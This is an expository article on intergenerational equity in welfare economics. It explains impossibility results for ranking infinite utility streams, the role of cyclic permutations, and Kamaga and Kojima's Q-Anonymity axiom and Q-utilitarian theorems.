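# Kamaga and Kojima on Q-anonymity and the ranking of infinite utility streams

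## Why is it hard to rank infinite utility streams impartially?

In welfare economics, an infinite utility stream is an endless list x = (x1, x2, x3, ...) in which x1 is the welfare, or utility, of the first generation, x2 that of the second, and so on. Economists and philosophers rank these streams to compare policies whose effects have no natural end date, such as how much a society should save or how fast it may cut down a forest. Since the 1960s, a small number of researchers have studied which rankings treat all generations alike and still count every gain in welfare as an improvement. In 2009, Kohei Kamaga and Takashi Kojima published an article in *Social Choice and Welfare* that combines an unusually strong requirement of equal treatment with standard ways to compare distributions of welfare, including the utilitarian one. Understanding their approach requires knowing the impossibility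 results that came before it.

The obvious utilitarian method is to add up the utilities and prefer the larger total, which works for any finite number of generations. With infinitely many, (1, 1, 1, ...) and (2, 2, 2, ...) both add up to infinity, so the totals tie even though every generation has more in the second stream. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) explains that this problem is general, because the standard sum does not distinguish between streams once their totals are infinite.

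Economists usually avoid this problem by discounting. They multiply the utility of generation i by α^(i−1), for some number α between 0 and 1, and then add. This gives bounded streams finite totals, but the weights on later generations shrink quickly. In *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (2014), Luc Lauwers reports that at a discount rate of 1.4 percent, a dollar invested today must yield about 16 dollars in period 200 to beat consuming it now. At 2.7 percent, it must yield about 206 dollars. Frank Ramsey called discounting "ethically indefensible" in 1928, and Henry Sidgwick had already argued that when a person lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. Anyone who agrees with them needs another way to compare the streams.

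### The axioms and the kinds of ranking

Most of the literature builds on two axioms. *Strong Pareto* requires that stream x be strictly better than stream y if no generation is worse off in x and at least one is better off. *Finite Anonymity* requires that rearranging the utilities of finitely many generations leave a stream equally good, so (5, 1, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 5, 1, 1, ...) are equally good. Discounting satisfies Strong Pareto but violates Finite Anonymity, since it favours the stream where the 5 comes first. Finite Anonymity is a modest demand because it does not apply to rearrangements that move infinitely many generations. Requiring anonymity for all rearrangements would contradict Strong Pareto.

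The difficulty also depends on the kind of ranking required. The most demanding kind is a *social welfare function* (SWF), which gives each stream a real number, with higher numbers for better streams. A *social welfare order* (SWO) only has to rank every pair of streams as better, worse or equal, and do so transitively (if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z). Every SWF yields an SWO, but not every SWO can be represented by an SWF. Dictionary order on pairs of real numbers, for example, ranks any two such pairs, but no assignment of single real numbers reproduces it. The weakest kind is a *social welfare relation* (SWR), which must be transitive and reflexive (each stream is at least as good as itself) but may leave some pairs of streams unranked.

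### Why no social welfare function will do

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, published the field's founding impossibility theorem and credited it to Menahem Yaari. He measured the distance between two streams by the largest gap between them in any one generation (the *sup metric*). An SWF is continuous in this metric if small enough changes to everybody's utility make only a small difference to the value of the stream. If utilities can take any value between 0 and 1, no continuous SWF satisfies both Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity.

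In *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with Intergenerational Equity* (2003), Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed that no SWF satisfies the two axioms, even without continuity and even if the only possible utilities are 0 and 1. One could otherwise blame continuity for the impossibility, since it is a technical requirement and the two axioms are ethical. Continuity also depends on the choice of metric, as Lauwers points out. If every two distinct streams are at distance 1 from each other, every order is continuous and the condition rules nothing out. Basu and Mitra's proof supposes that there is such a function, W, and shows that it would need more non-overlapping intervals than the real line can contain.

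1. Number the rational numbers between 0 and 1 in some order, r1, r2, r3, and so on. The order 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5, ... will do.
2. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the stream that gives generation n utility 1 if rn is less than p, and 0 otherwise. These streams are nested. If p is less than q, then x(q) is nowhere below x(p), and it is higher for infinitely many generations, because infinitely many rationals lie between p and q.
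3. Turn the earliest 0 in x(p) into a 1, and call the new stream y(p). By Strong Pareto, W(y(p)) is greater than W(x(p)), so there is an open interval of real numbers between the two values.
4. Take any p less than q. Then x(q) is strictly better than y(p). Let k be the generation whose utility went up in step 3. If k has utility 1 in x(q), then x(q) is nowhere below y(p) and is higher for infinitely many generations, and Strong Pareto gives the result. If k has utility 0 in x(q), pick a generation j that has 1 in x(q) and 0 in x(p), and exchange the utilities of j and k in y(p). By Finite Anonymity the exchange leaves y(p) equally good, and x(q) now dominates it, so Strong Pareto applies again.
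5. It follows that the interval for p lies entirely below the interval for q. There is one interval for each real number between 0 and 1, and no two of them overlap. But each interval contains a rational number, and there are only countably many rationals, whereas the real numbers are uncountable. So W cannot exist.

Impartiality causes the difficulty in step 4. With the numbering in step 1, for example, y(0.3) begins (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and x(0.45) begins (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, ...). Strong Pareto alone cannot compare them, since y(0.3) is ahead in generation 1 and x(0.45) in generation 2. But impartiality lets us exchange the first two utilities of y(0.3), which gives (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), and Strong Pareto ranks x(0.45) above this stream.

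The theorem also covers Diamond's case and extends it to orders. Lauwers notes that a complete ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto and is continuous in the sup metric always has a numerical representation. A continuous SWO would therefore yield the kind of SWF that Basu and Mitra ruled out. Some weaker versions of the Pareto axiom do permit an SWF, as the table of known results in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2020) shows. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) continues the search for such versions.

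### An order that exists but that nobody can describe

The contradiction arose because there are too few real numbers, so it helps, in one sense, to rank streams without assigning them numbers. Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, proved that an SWO satisfying both axioms exists.

His proof starts from an incomplete ranking, the *Suppes–Sen grading principle*, which ranks x at least as high as y if rearranging finitely many utilities in x can produce a stream that is nowhere below y. For example, the first generation is better off in (3, 1, 2, 2, ...) than in (1, 2, 2, 2, ...), but the second is worse off. Exchanging the 3 and the 1 gives (1, 3, 2, 2, ...), which is nowhere below (1, 2, 2, 2, ...), so the principle favours the stream with the 3. By Kenneth Arrow's version of a 1930 theorem by Edward Szpilrajn, every reflexive and transitive relation has a complete extension that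 keeps all its strict preferences and ties. Any such extension of the grading principle satisfies both axioms. Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura proved the converse in *The Possibility of Ordering Infinite Utility Streams* (2004), so the SWOs that satisfy Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity are exactly these extensions.

Szpilrajn's theorem depends on the axiom of choice, the assumption in set theory that for any family of non-empty sets there is a function that picks one member from each, even if nobody can state a rule for picking. An existence proof of this sort is *non-constructive*, meaning that it shows something exists without describing it. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, borrows an image from Hermann Weyl, who compared such a proof to announcing a treasure without giving its location. Economists still use the word this way.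 In *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (2026), constructing an order means producing it without the axiom of choice or a similar device.

Lauwers also gives a recipe for complete orders that shows which rule is missing. For streams x and y, collect every horizon n at which the first n utilities of x add up to at least as much as those of y. Stream x ranks at least as high as y if that set of horizons is "decisive". The recipe requires that a set omitting only finitely many horizons is decisive, that any set containing a decisive set is decisive, and that the overlap of two decisive sets is decisive. The order is complete if, in addition, exactly one of each set of horizons and its complement is decisive. For example, (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is ahead of (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) at every odd horizon, and their totals are level at every even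 horizon. If the even horizons are decisive, the streams tie. If the odd horizons are decisive, the stream that starts with 1 is strictly better. Neither axiom settles which set is decisive, and the recipe needs a choice like this for every set of horizons, with all the choices consistent. Mathematicians call such a system of choices a free ultrafilter, which is itself a non-constructive object.

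Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that any proof would need the axiom of choice. William Zame and Lauwers independently confirmed this.

Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, used probability to show that an SWO satisfying both axioms cannot be *measurable*. Measurable here means that, for two random streams, the event "one stream is at least as good as the other" has a well-defined probability. The argument is simplest when the only utilities are 0 and 1. Suppose that a measurable SWO satisfies both axioms, and generate two streams by tossing a fair coin for each generation in each stream. Rearranging finitely many tosses within either stream cannot affect which is better, so by the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, the probability that the first stream is strictly better is 0 or 1. By symmetry, the second stream has the same probability of being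 strictly better. The two probabilities cannot both be 1, so both are 0, and the streams are almost certain to be equally good. Hence some fixed stream z is exactly as good as almost every stream. Now switch generation 1's utility from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, in every stream that is as good as z. Strong Pareto makes each of these streams strictly better or strictly worse than it was, so none is still as good as z. But reversing a fair coin toss changes no probabilities, so the original and altered sets of streams both have probability 1, which is impossible because they have no member in common.

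So no such order is measurable. But in 1970 Robert Solovay, assuming that certain stronger axioms are consistent, built a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. His model satisfies the usual Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and a weak form of the axiom of choice called dependent choice, which allows an endless sequence of choices, each depending on the ones before. These axioms suffice for classical analysis and almost all formal economics, but they are not enough to prove that an SWO with both properties exists, since Solovay's model contains none. Zame also gives "cannot be explicitly described" an exact meaning: no formula of set theory defines a ranking that one can prove, even with the full axiom of choice, to be complete and to have both properties.

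Lauwers took a combinatorial approach. If every pair of natural numbers is coloured red or blue, then by a theorem of Ramsey's, some infinite set of numbers has all its pairs the same colour. The same is true for triples or for groups of any fixed finite size, but it can fail when infinite sets of numbers are coloured instead. A *non-Ramsey set* is a collection of infinite sets of natural numbers such that every infinite set has some infinite subsets inside the collection and some outside it. Adrian Mathias showed in 1977 that Solovay's model has no non-Ramsey sets, so proving that they exist also requires something beyond dependent choice.

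Any SWO satisfying the two axioms would produce such a collection. An infinite set S of dates cuts time into blocks. One stream gives utility 1 to the odd-numbered blocks and 0 to the rest, and a second stream swaps the 1s and 0s. S belongs to the collection if the second stream is strictly better. Deleting the earliest date from S swaps the two streams, except on a finite block at the start, so every set in the collection has a subset outside it. For a set outside the collection, Lauwers finds other deletions that produce a subset inside it. When S contains every date, the two streams are (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), the same awkward pair as before.

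### Settling for incomplete rankings

Economists disagree about the value of Svensson's theorem. Bossert and colleagues, writing before Zame and Lauwers had published, found such possibility results very encouraging because they considered continuity and numerical representation technical rather than ethical requirements. Lauwers, in his later survey, replies in effect that a bare existence proof adds almost nothing to the debate over how to order streams. Lauwers seems right about policy choices, because a planner cannot apply a ranking that nobody can state. But the characterization by Bossert and colleagues is still useful because it identifies pairs of streams that all the indescribable orders rank the same way, and economists can state an incomplete ranking of those pairs.

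Much of the literature studies incomplete relations, which leave some pairs of streams unranked. Demichelis, Mitra and Sorger (2010), in *Intergenerational equity and stationarity*, and Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, trace this work to the impossibility theorems. Zame proved that a strict ranking unaffected by finite rearrangements leaves almost all pairs of streams unranked when utilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1. How much this matters depends on which pairs come up in practice. Two policies that differ for a thousand years and then have identical effects produce a pair of streams that random draws would almost never generate, and an incomplete ranking may still rank that pair easily.

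The Suppes–Sen principle is the natural minimum, since every SWR that satisfies Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity has to include its verdicts. It leaves out a great deal that a utilitarian would want. It cannot compare (4, 1, 1, 1, ...) with (2, 2, 1, 1, ...), although the two differ only in the first two generations, whose total is 5 in one stream and 4 in the other. Basu and Mitra supplied the missing addition in *Utilitarianism for Infinite Utility Streams* (2007). Under the *Basu–Mitra utilitarian relation*, x is at least as good as y if there is some n for which

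x1 + ... + xn ≥ y1 + ... + yn, and xi ≥ yi for every i > n.

The relation ranks x at least as high as y if, for some n, the first n utilities in x have at least as large a sum as those in y, and no later utility in x is lower than the corresponding one in y. With n = 2, it ranks (4, 1, 1, 1, ...) above (2, 2, 1, 1, ...). The relation satisfies both axioms and preserves every ranking made by the grading principle, and its definition uses only arithmetic.

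The relation still leaves many pairs of streams unranked. For example, it does not rank (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) against (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...), although both sum to 1, because the second stream's running total is below 1 at every finite horizon, while the first stream has lower utility in every generation after the first.

The relation also cannot rank the alternating streams (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). For the first to be at least as good as the second, there would have to be a generation after which it is nowhere lower, but it is lower in every even generation. The second is lower in every odd generation, so the reverse ranking fails too. The opening sums therefore do not matter, and raising generation 1's utility does not help. The stream (2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) has a larger total than (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) at every horizon, but the relation cannot rank that pair either.

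A ranking can satisfy Finite Anonymity and still not compare (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) with (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). This is odd for an impartial ranking, because exchanging generation 1 with generation 2, generation 3 with generation 4, and so on turns one stream into the other. Finite Anonymity requires indifference to any finite number of these exchanges, but it does not apply to all of them together, because they move infinitely many generations.

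## How far can anonymity be extended without violating Strong Pareto?

Finite Anonymity even allows a strict preference between the two alternating streams. *On the extensions of the infinite-horizon leximin and the overtaking criteria* (Kamaga and Kojima, 2008) gives the example of the catching-up criterion, which compares running totals at successive horizons and ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) strictly above (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Lauwers regards such a preference as a form of impatience, which seems right, since the first stream's only advantage is that its 1s come sooner.

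### Why full anonymity fails

Full anonymity, under which every rearrangement leaves a stream equally good, would be the simplest remedy, but Luc van Liedekerke in 1995 and Lauwers in 1997 showed that it contradicts Strong Pareto. Suppose one stream endlessly repeats a block of ninety-nine 1s followed by a 0, and another endlessly repeats a block of one 1 followed by ninety-nine 0s. Both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so some rearrangement turns one into the other, and full anonymity makes them equally good. But the first stream is higher in 98 of every 100 generations and never lower, so Strong Pareto makes it strictly better.

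In a note separate from his paper on non-Ramsey sets, Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, identifies the kind of rearrangement that causes the trouble. Write the generations in a chain that is endless in both directions:

..., 7, 5, 3, 1, 2, 4, 6, ...

Suppose the generations are arranged in a chain, ..., 5, 3, 1, 2, 4, 6, ..., and each is given the utility of its neighbour to the right. In the stream (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), the odd generations have 0 and the even ones have 1, so the utilities along the chain are ..., 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, .... The shift changes only generation 1's utility, from 0 to 1. The result, (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), is a rearrangement of the original stream that also dominates it. Full anonymity implies that the two streams are equally good, while Strong Pareto implies that the new one is better.

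Weakening the Pareto axiom would not remove the conflict if utilities can take more values. Give generations 1, 3, 5, ... the utilities 1, 1/3, 1/5, ..., and give generations 2, 4, 6, ... the utilities 2 − 1/2, 2 − 1/4, 2 − 1/6, .... Utility then rises at every step along the chain, so the same shift makes every generation better off. Full anonymity therefore conflicts even with an axiom that requires a strict ranking only when everybody gains.

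Lauwers (2011), in *Strong anonymity and infinite streams*, raises a further objection that does not depend on Pareto axioms. Suppose that generations 10, 100, 1,000 and so on have utilities below 1, and every other generation has a utility of one million. A rearrangement can reverse this, giving one million to generations 10, 100, 1,000, ... and less than 1 to everyone else. Lauwers finds indifference between the two streams hard to defend. Generations come in a fixed order, he argues, and an event that happens once a week differs from one that happens once a year, even if both happen infinitely often. He would therefore admit only rearrangements that preserve the *density* of every group of generations, meaning the share of the first t generations that belong to the group, as t grows. This condition is reasonable, but allowing all such rearrangements still conflicts with Strong Pareto,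 because the shift along the chain moves each utility by at most two places and so preserves all densities.

### Which permutations are safe on their own?

The shift conflicts with Strong Pareto because its chain of generations never returns to its starting point. Every permutation divides the generations into separate cycles, finite or infinite. We find the cycle of generation n by following where the permutation sends n, then where it sends that generation, and so on. A permutation is *cyclic* if this path returns to n after finitely many steps for every n, so that all its cycles are finite. A cyclic permutation can have infinitely many cycles, and their lengths need not have an upper limit.

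A single permutation is compatible with Strong Pareto exactly when it is cyclic, meaning that all its cycles are finite. If they are, the permutation only rearranges utilities within each cycle and leaves the cycle's sum unchanged. Nobody can gain unless somebody else in the same cycle loses, so the rearranged stream can never dominate the original. If some cycle is infinite, we can lay it out as a chain and give 0 to everyone up to a certain point and 1 to everyone after it. The shift then produces an improvement, as it did above. Tapan Mitra and Kaushik Basu first published this result in 2007, with a proof that requires a rich set of possible utilities. Lauwers's proof requires only the utilities 0 and 1.

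Requiring permutations to be cyclic is a much weaker restriction than requiring them to be finite. A cyclic permutation can move every generation, and it can exchange generations that are arbitrarily far apart. For example, swapping generations 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on turns (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) into (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). This permutation has only cycles of length two, so it is compatible with Strong Pareto.

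### Why safe permutations can clash

Requiring indifference to all cyclic permutations would violate Strong Pareto, because two permutations that are each compatible with it can contradict it together. One such pair of cyclic permutations consists of π1, the exchange just described, and π2, which leaves generation 1 in place and exchanges 2 with 3, 4 with 5, 6 with 7, and so on.

1. By π1, (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) is as good as (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...).
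2. By π2, (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is as good as (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...).
3. By transitivity, the first stream is as good as the last. But the last stream gives generation 1 more and everybody else the same, so by Strong Pareto it is strictly better.

Performing the two exchanges in sequence produces the same endless chain as before. An impartial ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto can therefore be invariant under π1 or π2, but not both, even though π2 is just π1 started one generation later.

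So we have to look at the whole set of permutations that are harmless under a ranking. Leaving everything in place is harmless. If a permutation is harmless, so is undoing it, since indifference holds in both directions. And if two permutations are harmless, so is one followed by the other, because indifference is transitive. Mathematicians call a set of permutations with these three properties a *group*. The third property rules out accepting both π1 and π2. But Adachi, Cato and Kamaga (2010) showed in *Extended anonymity and Paretian relations on infinite utility streams* that a relation can admit all cyclic permutations at once if only its strict preferences have to be transitive.

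### The Mitra–Basu theorem and Q-Anonymity

These two conditions turn out to be all that is needed. In *On the Existence of Paretian Social Welfare Relations for Infinite Utility Streams* (2005), which became the 2007 chapter, Basu and Mitra characterized the permutations that a ranking satisfying Strong Pareto can treat as harmless. Their theorem has two directions:

- If an SWR satisfies Strong Pareto, the permutations that leave every stream equally good form a group, and all of them are cyclic.
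- For every group Q of cyclic permutations, there is an SWR that satisfies Strong Pareto and for which the harmless permutations are exactly those in Q.

The first direction follows from the arguments above. For the second, one can adapt the Suppes–Sen grading principle. Let x be at least as good as y if some permutation in Q turns x into a stream that is nowhere below y. This relation is transitive because one permutation in Q followed by another is also in Q.

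It also satisfies Strong Pareto. Suppose that x dominates y. Then x is at least as good as y without any rearrangement. For y to be at least as good as x, some permutation in Q would have to turn y into a stream that is nowhere below x. That stream would then dominate y, but a cyclic permutation cannot turn a stream into one that dominates it. So x is strictly better than y.

No permutation outside Q leaves every stream equally good. Lauwers shows that the relation ranks two streams as equally good only if a permutation in Q turns one into the other. In a stream such as (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...), no two generations have the same utility, so different permutations of it always give different streams. Any permutation that leaves this stream equally good must therefore be in Q.

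Kamaga and Kojima build their axiom on this theorem in *Q-anonymous social welfare relations on infinite utility streams* (2007), the working-paper version of their 2009 article. They fix a group Q of cyclic permutations that includes all the finite permutations. *Q-Anonymity* then requires that rearranging any stream by any permutation in Q produce an equally good stream.

Q-Anonymity is a family of axioms, one for each choice of Q. The weakest is Finite Anonymity, for which Q contains only the finite permutations. A larger Q gives a stronger axiom, but two choices of Q need not be comparable in strength, and they can rank particular streams differently. If Q contains π1, then (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) are equally good. If Q contains π2 instead, then (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is as good as (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which dominates (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), so the first of these streams is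 strictly better than the last. The theorem permits either choice, so anyone who thinks that the two alternating streams are obviously equally good has to defend π1 over π2 on other grounds.

### Fixed-step permutations

The most common choice beyond the finite permutations is the set of *fixed-step permutations*, from Lauwers's *Infinite utility* (1997). A permutation is fixed-step if, for some block length k, it moves utilities only within the blocks 1 to k, k + 1 to 2k, and so on. With k = 3, it may reorder generations 1, 2 and 3 in one way, generations 4, 5 and 6 in another, and so on. Every cycle is finite because it stays within one block. The fixed-step permutations also form a group. If one has block length 2 and another has block length 3, both keep utilities within blocks of 6, and so does one followed by the other.

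This group contains every finite permutation, because we can choose k large enough that the first block holds all the generations that move. It contains π1, with k = 2. It does not contain π2. For any k, the first 2k generations would have to exchange utilities only among themselves, but π2 exchanges generation 2k with generation 2k + 1.

Fixed-step anonymity settles some comparisons that the Basu–Mitra utilitarian relation leaves open, such as (2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) against (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). It makes the second stream as good as (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which the first stream dominates, so the first is strictly better. Fixed-step permutations also meet Lauwers's density condition, because they change the number of a group's members among the first t generations by at most k, and the effect on the group's share goes to zero as t grows.

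### How large can Q be?

A larger Q is attractive because anonymity lets us rank many more pairs of streams. Lauwers illustrates this with a finite number n of generations whose utilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. The Pareto axiom alone ranks two such lists with probability 2^(1−n), and adding anonymity raises the probability to 2/(n + 1). For ten generations, the probability rises from about 0.2 percent to about 18 percent. If the only utilities are 0 and 1, the two axioms together rank every pair of finite lists by counting the 1s.

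With infinitely many generations, the fixed-step group does not achieve this. Lauwers's example is a pair of streams, one with 1s in generations 1, 6, 15, 28, ... and the other with 1s in generations 3, 10, 21, 36, .... The 1s in the two streams alternate, but the gaps between them grow. For any block length, some later blocks contain a 1 from one stream and none from the other, so no fixed-step permutation can make either stream match or exceed the other.

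A larger group can rank them, but, as before, it can include at most one of two permutations. If it includes the one that exchanges 1 with 3, 6 with 10, 15 with 21, and so on, the streams are equally good. If it includes the one that exchanges 3 with 6, 10 with 15, 21 with 28, and so on, the first stream is strictly better.

Demichelis and colleagues give a general way to build such groups, which can be explained with *checkpoints*. A date m is a checkpoint of a permutation if the first m generations exchange utilities only among themselves. A permutation with infinitely many checkpoints must be cyclic, because every cycle lies within the first m generations for some checkpoint m. If two permutations share infinitely many checkpoints, applying one after the other preserves those checkpoints, so the combination is also cyclic. π1 and π2 share no checkpoints, because those of π1 are the even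 numbers and those of π2 are the odd numbers. To build a group, one therefore chooses a collection of checkpoint sequences in which any two have a common subsequence that is also in the collection.

The fixed-step group uses the sequences k, 2k, 3k, .... Demichelis and colleagues replace these with powers. For a whole number ℓ, their group Gℓ consists of the permutations for which some k makes all of k^ℓ, (2k)^ℓ, (3k)^ℓ, ... checkpoints. G1 is the fixed-step group. G2 contains every fixed-step permutation, because k², (2k)², (3k)², ... are all multiples of k. It also contains permutations that are not fixed-step, such as the one that exchanges 2 with 4, 5 with 9, 10 with 16, and so on. This permutation is in G2 with k equal to 1, since its checkpoints are 1, 4, 9, 16, ..., but it is not fixed-step because the blocks between checkpoints keep getting longer. By the same reasoning, G4 is larger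 than G2, G8 is larger than G4, and so on without end.

The fixed-step group is not *maximal*, meaning that a larger group of cyclic permutations contains it. Lauwers was the first to answer this question, which Basu and Mitra had left open, and Demichelis and colleagues confirmed the answer with groups that can be defined in one line. Adachi and colleagues found another explicit example by joining the fixed-step group to a group based on powers. Their method works for any two groups of cyclic permutations if every finite combination of members of the two groups is cyclic.

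A permutation with no checkpoints can still belong to a permissible group. Demichelis and colleagues give the example of a permutation that exchanges 1 with 3, 2 with 5, 4 with 7, 6 with 9, and so on, which generates a permissible group together with the finite permutations. It is also impossible to accept all permutations that have infinitely many checkpoints, which the literature calls *variable-step* permutations. Lauwers proved that every permutation is a composition of two variable-step permutations, so a transitive ranking that is indifferent to all of them satisfies full anonymity.

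### Why nobody can write down a maximal group

Lauwers also describes what a maximal group would look like. Each cyclic permutation divides the generations into finite cells, one for each cycle. He considers groups that, if they contain a permutation, also contain every other rearrangement within its cells. For instance, a group that contains π1 must also contain the permutations that exchange only some of the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6), .... One can describe such a group by listing the partitions it permits, which are the divisions of the generations into finite cells within which utilities may be rearranged freely.

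Merging two partitions means joining any cells that overlap. The partitions are compatible if all cells remain finite after the merger. The cells of π1 are {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, ..., and those of π2 are {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, .... Since {1, 2} overlaps with {2, 3}, which overlaps with {3, 4}, and so on, merging π1 and π2 puts all generations in a single infinite cell. In a permissible group, the merger of any two permitted partitions must be a permitted partition with finite cells.

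Under this condition, a maximal group must permit every partition into finite cells unless it already permits an incompatible one. A collection of partitions with these properties is an *ultrafilter on the lattice of partitions* ("lattice" refers to the ordering of partitions from finer to coarser). Like the free ultrafilters behind complete orders, it is non-constructive. Lauwers showed that a Q built from checkpoints is maximal if and only if the permitted sets of checkpoints form a free ultrafilter. For a maximal Q of this kind, either the even numbers are a permitted set and Q contains π1, or the odd numbers are and Q contains π2. As with the decisive horizons, every other way of splitting the dates in two requires a similar choice, so nobody can write down such a Q.

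Lauwers's proof covers only groups with the extra property about cells, but later papers, including those by Kamaga and Kojima and by Adachi and colleagues, cite the result for maximal groups in general. The difference could matter, because Lauwers gives two cyclic permutations whose cells merge into one infinite cell even though composing them in either order produces only finite cycles. Without the extra property, therefore, incompatible partitions do not immediately lead to a forbidden permutation.

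Kamaga and Kojima state their theorems for an arbitrary Q, so the theorems hold for maximal groups too, but they recommend the fixed-step group for practical purposes because it has an explicit description. That is a good reason to prefer it to a maximal group, but not to G2 or G4, which are just as explicit, give stronger axioms and also preserve densities. The fixed-step group is simpler than G2 and G4, and economists have used it more often, but neither fact makes it a better account of impartiality.

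## What did Kamaga and Kojima prove?

Strong Pareto and Q-Anonymity cannot rank (4, 1, 1, 1, ...) against (2, 2, 1, 1, ...), whichever group Q we choose. Only the first stream contains a 4, and only the second has two utilities above 1, so no rearrangement of either stream is at least as high as the other in every generation. Settling conflicts like this one, in which one generation gains and another loses, requires a further axiom. In 2004, Geir Asheim and Bertil Tungodden objected that the Suppes–Sen grading principle leaves many such conflicts open and that Finite Anonymity is too weak a form of impartiality. To answer both objections together, Kamaga and Kojima asked whether a ranking can satisfy Strong Pareto, Q-Anonymity and a principle for conflicts between two generations.

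Banerjee (2006), in *On the extension of the utilitarian and Suppes-Sen social welfare relations*, had already extended the Basu–Mitra utilitarian relation to satisfy Q-Anonymity and found axioms that characterize the result. But he considered only groups Q within the fixed-step group, which excludes G2, G4 and every maximal group. Kamaga and Kojima's draft of March 2008 also dealt only with fixed-step permutations. By August 2008, they had proved their theorems for every group of cyclic permutations that contains the finite ones. The theorem numbers used here are from that version.

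### The Q-closure

All the theorems use the same construction. For any SWR and group Q, the *Q-closure* of the SWR ranks x at least as high as y if some permutation P in Q turns x into a stream, Px, that is at least as good as y under the original SWR. Rearranging y instead of x would give the same result, because Q also contains the permutation that undoes P.

The Q-closure of the Basu–Mitra utilitarian relation is the *Q-utilitarian relation*. It ranks x at least as high as y if there are a permutation P in Q and a number n for which

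(Px)1 + ... + (Px)n ≥ y1 + ... + yn, and (Px)i ≥ yi for every i > n.

Kamaga and Kojima (2007), in *Q-Anonymity and preference continuity*, give the example of the streams (1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). The first has the larger running total at every odd horizon and the second at every even one, so even the catching-up criterion cannot rank them. The Q-utilitarian relation can rank them if Q is the fixed-step group, because exchanging neighbouring entries turns the second stream into (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which dominates the first.

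### Two axioms that lead to utilitarianism

Under *Incremental Equity*, two streams are equally good if they differ only in the utilities of two generations and one generation gains exactly as much as the other loses. For example, moving one unit from generation 2 to generation 1 turns (1, 5, 0, 0, ...) into (2, 4, 0, 0, ...), which is equally good. The same holds if the unit goes from the worse-off generation to the better-off one.

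Incremental Equity implies Finite Anonymity, because exchanging the utilities of two generations amounts to transferring the difference between them, and every finite permutation is a sequence of such exchanges. By Proposition 1, an SWR satisfies Strong Pareto and Incremental Equity if and only if the Basu–Mitra utilitarian relation is a *subrelation* of it, meaning that the SWR keeps all the relation's strict preferences and ties.

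To see why, compare (5, 0, 1, ...) with (2, 2, 2, ...), which are identical from generation 4 on. Both total 6 over the first three generations. Transferring 3 units from generation 1 to generation 3 gives (2, 0, 4, ...), and then transferring 2 units from generation 3 to generation 2 gives (2, 2, 2, ...). Each transfer leaves the stream equally good, so the original streams are equally good too. The same method works for any finite number of generations. If x has the larger total, we can use transfers to give every generation up to n what it has in y, except that generation 1 also receives the surplus. The new stream is as good as x, and by Strong Pareto it is better than y.

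Banerjee used a different axiom, *Partial Translation Scale Invariance*. Under this axiom, if x and y are identical after some generation, adding the same stream to both must not change their ranking. The amount added may differ between generations.

This axiom limits the information about utility that a ranking may use. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) makes the corresponding assumption for finite populations, that we can compare the sizes of different people's gains and losses but not their levels of utility. If each person's utility scale can have its own zero point, it is meaningless to say that one person is better off than another. This rules out giving priority to the worse off. Someone might prefer (2, 3) to (1, 5) because its lowest utility is higher. Adding 10 to the first generation's utility in both gives (12, 3) and (11, 5),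 and the same reason now favours the second option.

Given Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity, Partial Translation Scale Invariance is equivalent to Incremental Equity, although the two seem quite different. Compare (2, 4, ...) with (1, 5, ...), where later generations have the same utilities in both. Adding 3 to generation 1 gives (5, 4, ...) and (4, 5, ...), which are equally good by Finite Anonymity. By Partial Translation Scale Invariance, subtracting the 3 again does not change the ranking, so the original streams are equally good, as Incremental Equity requires. The same argument works for any transfer. Conversely, given Incremental Equity and Strong Pareto, the ranking of two streams that are identical after some generation depends only on their totals up to that generation. Adding the same amounts to both streams does not change which total is larger, so it does not change the ranking.

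### The utilitarian theorems

Theorem 3 states that a social welfare relation satisfies Strong Pareto, Q-Anonymity and Incremental Equity if and only if the Q-utilitarian relation is a subrelation of it. Theorem 4 gives the same result with Partial Translation Scale Invariance in place of Incremental Equity, and so extends Banerjee's result beyond the fixed-step group.

Neither theorem gives someone who rejects utilitarianism much reason to accept it. Anyone who cares about inequality will reject Incremental Equity, because the axiom makes the direction of a transfer irrelevant. Kamaga and Kojima acknowledge that the axiom may seem too strong to describe a ranking well. They use it because it concerns the same conflicts between two generations as the standard equity axioms, so readers can see where the utilitarian and egalitarian rankings differ.

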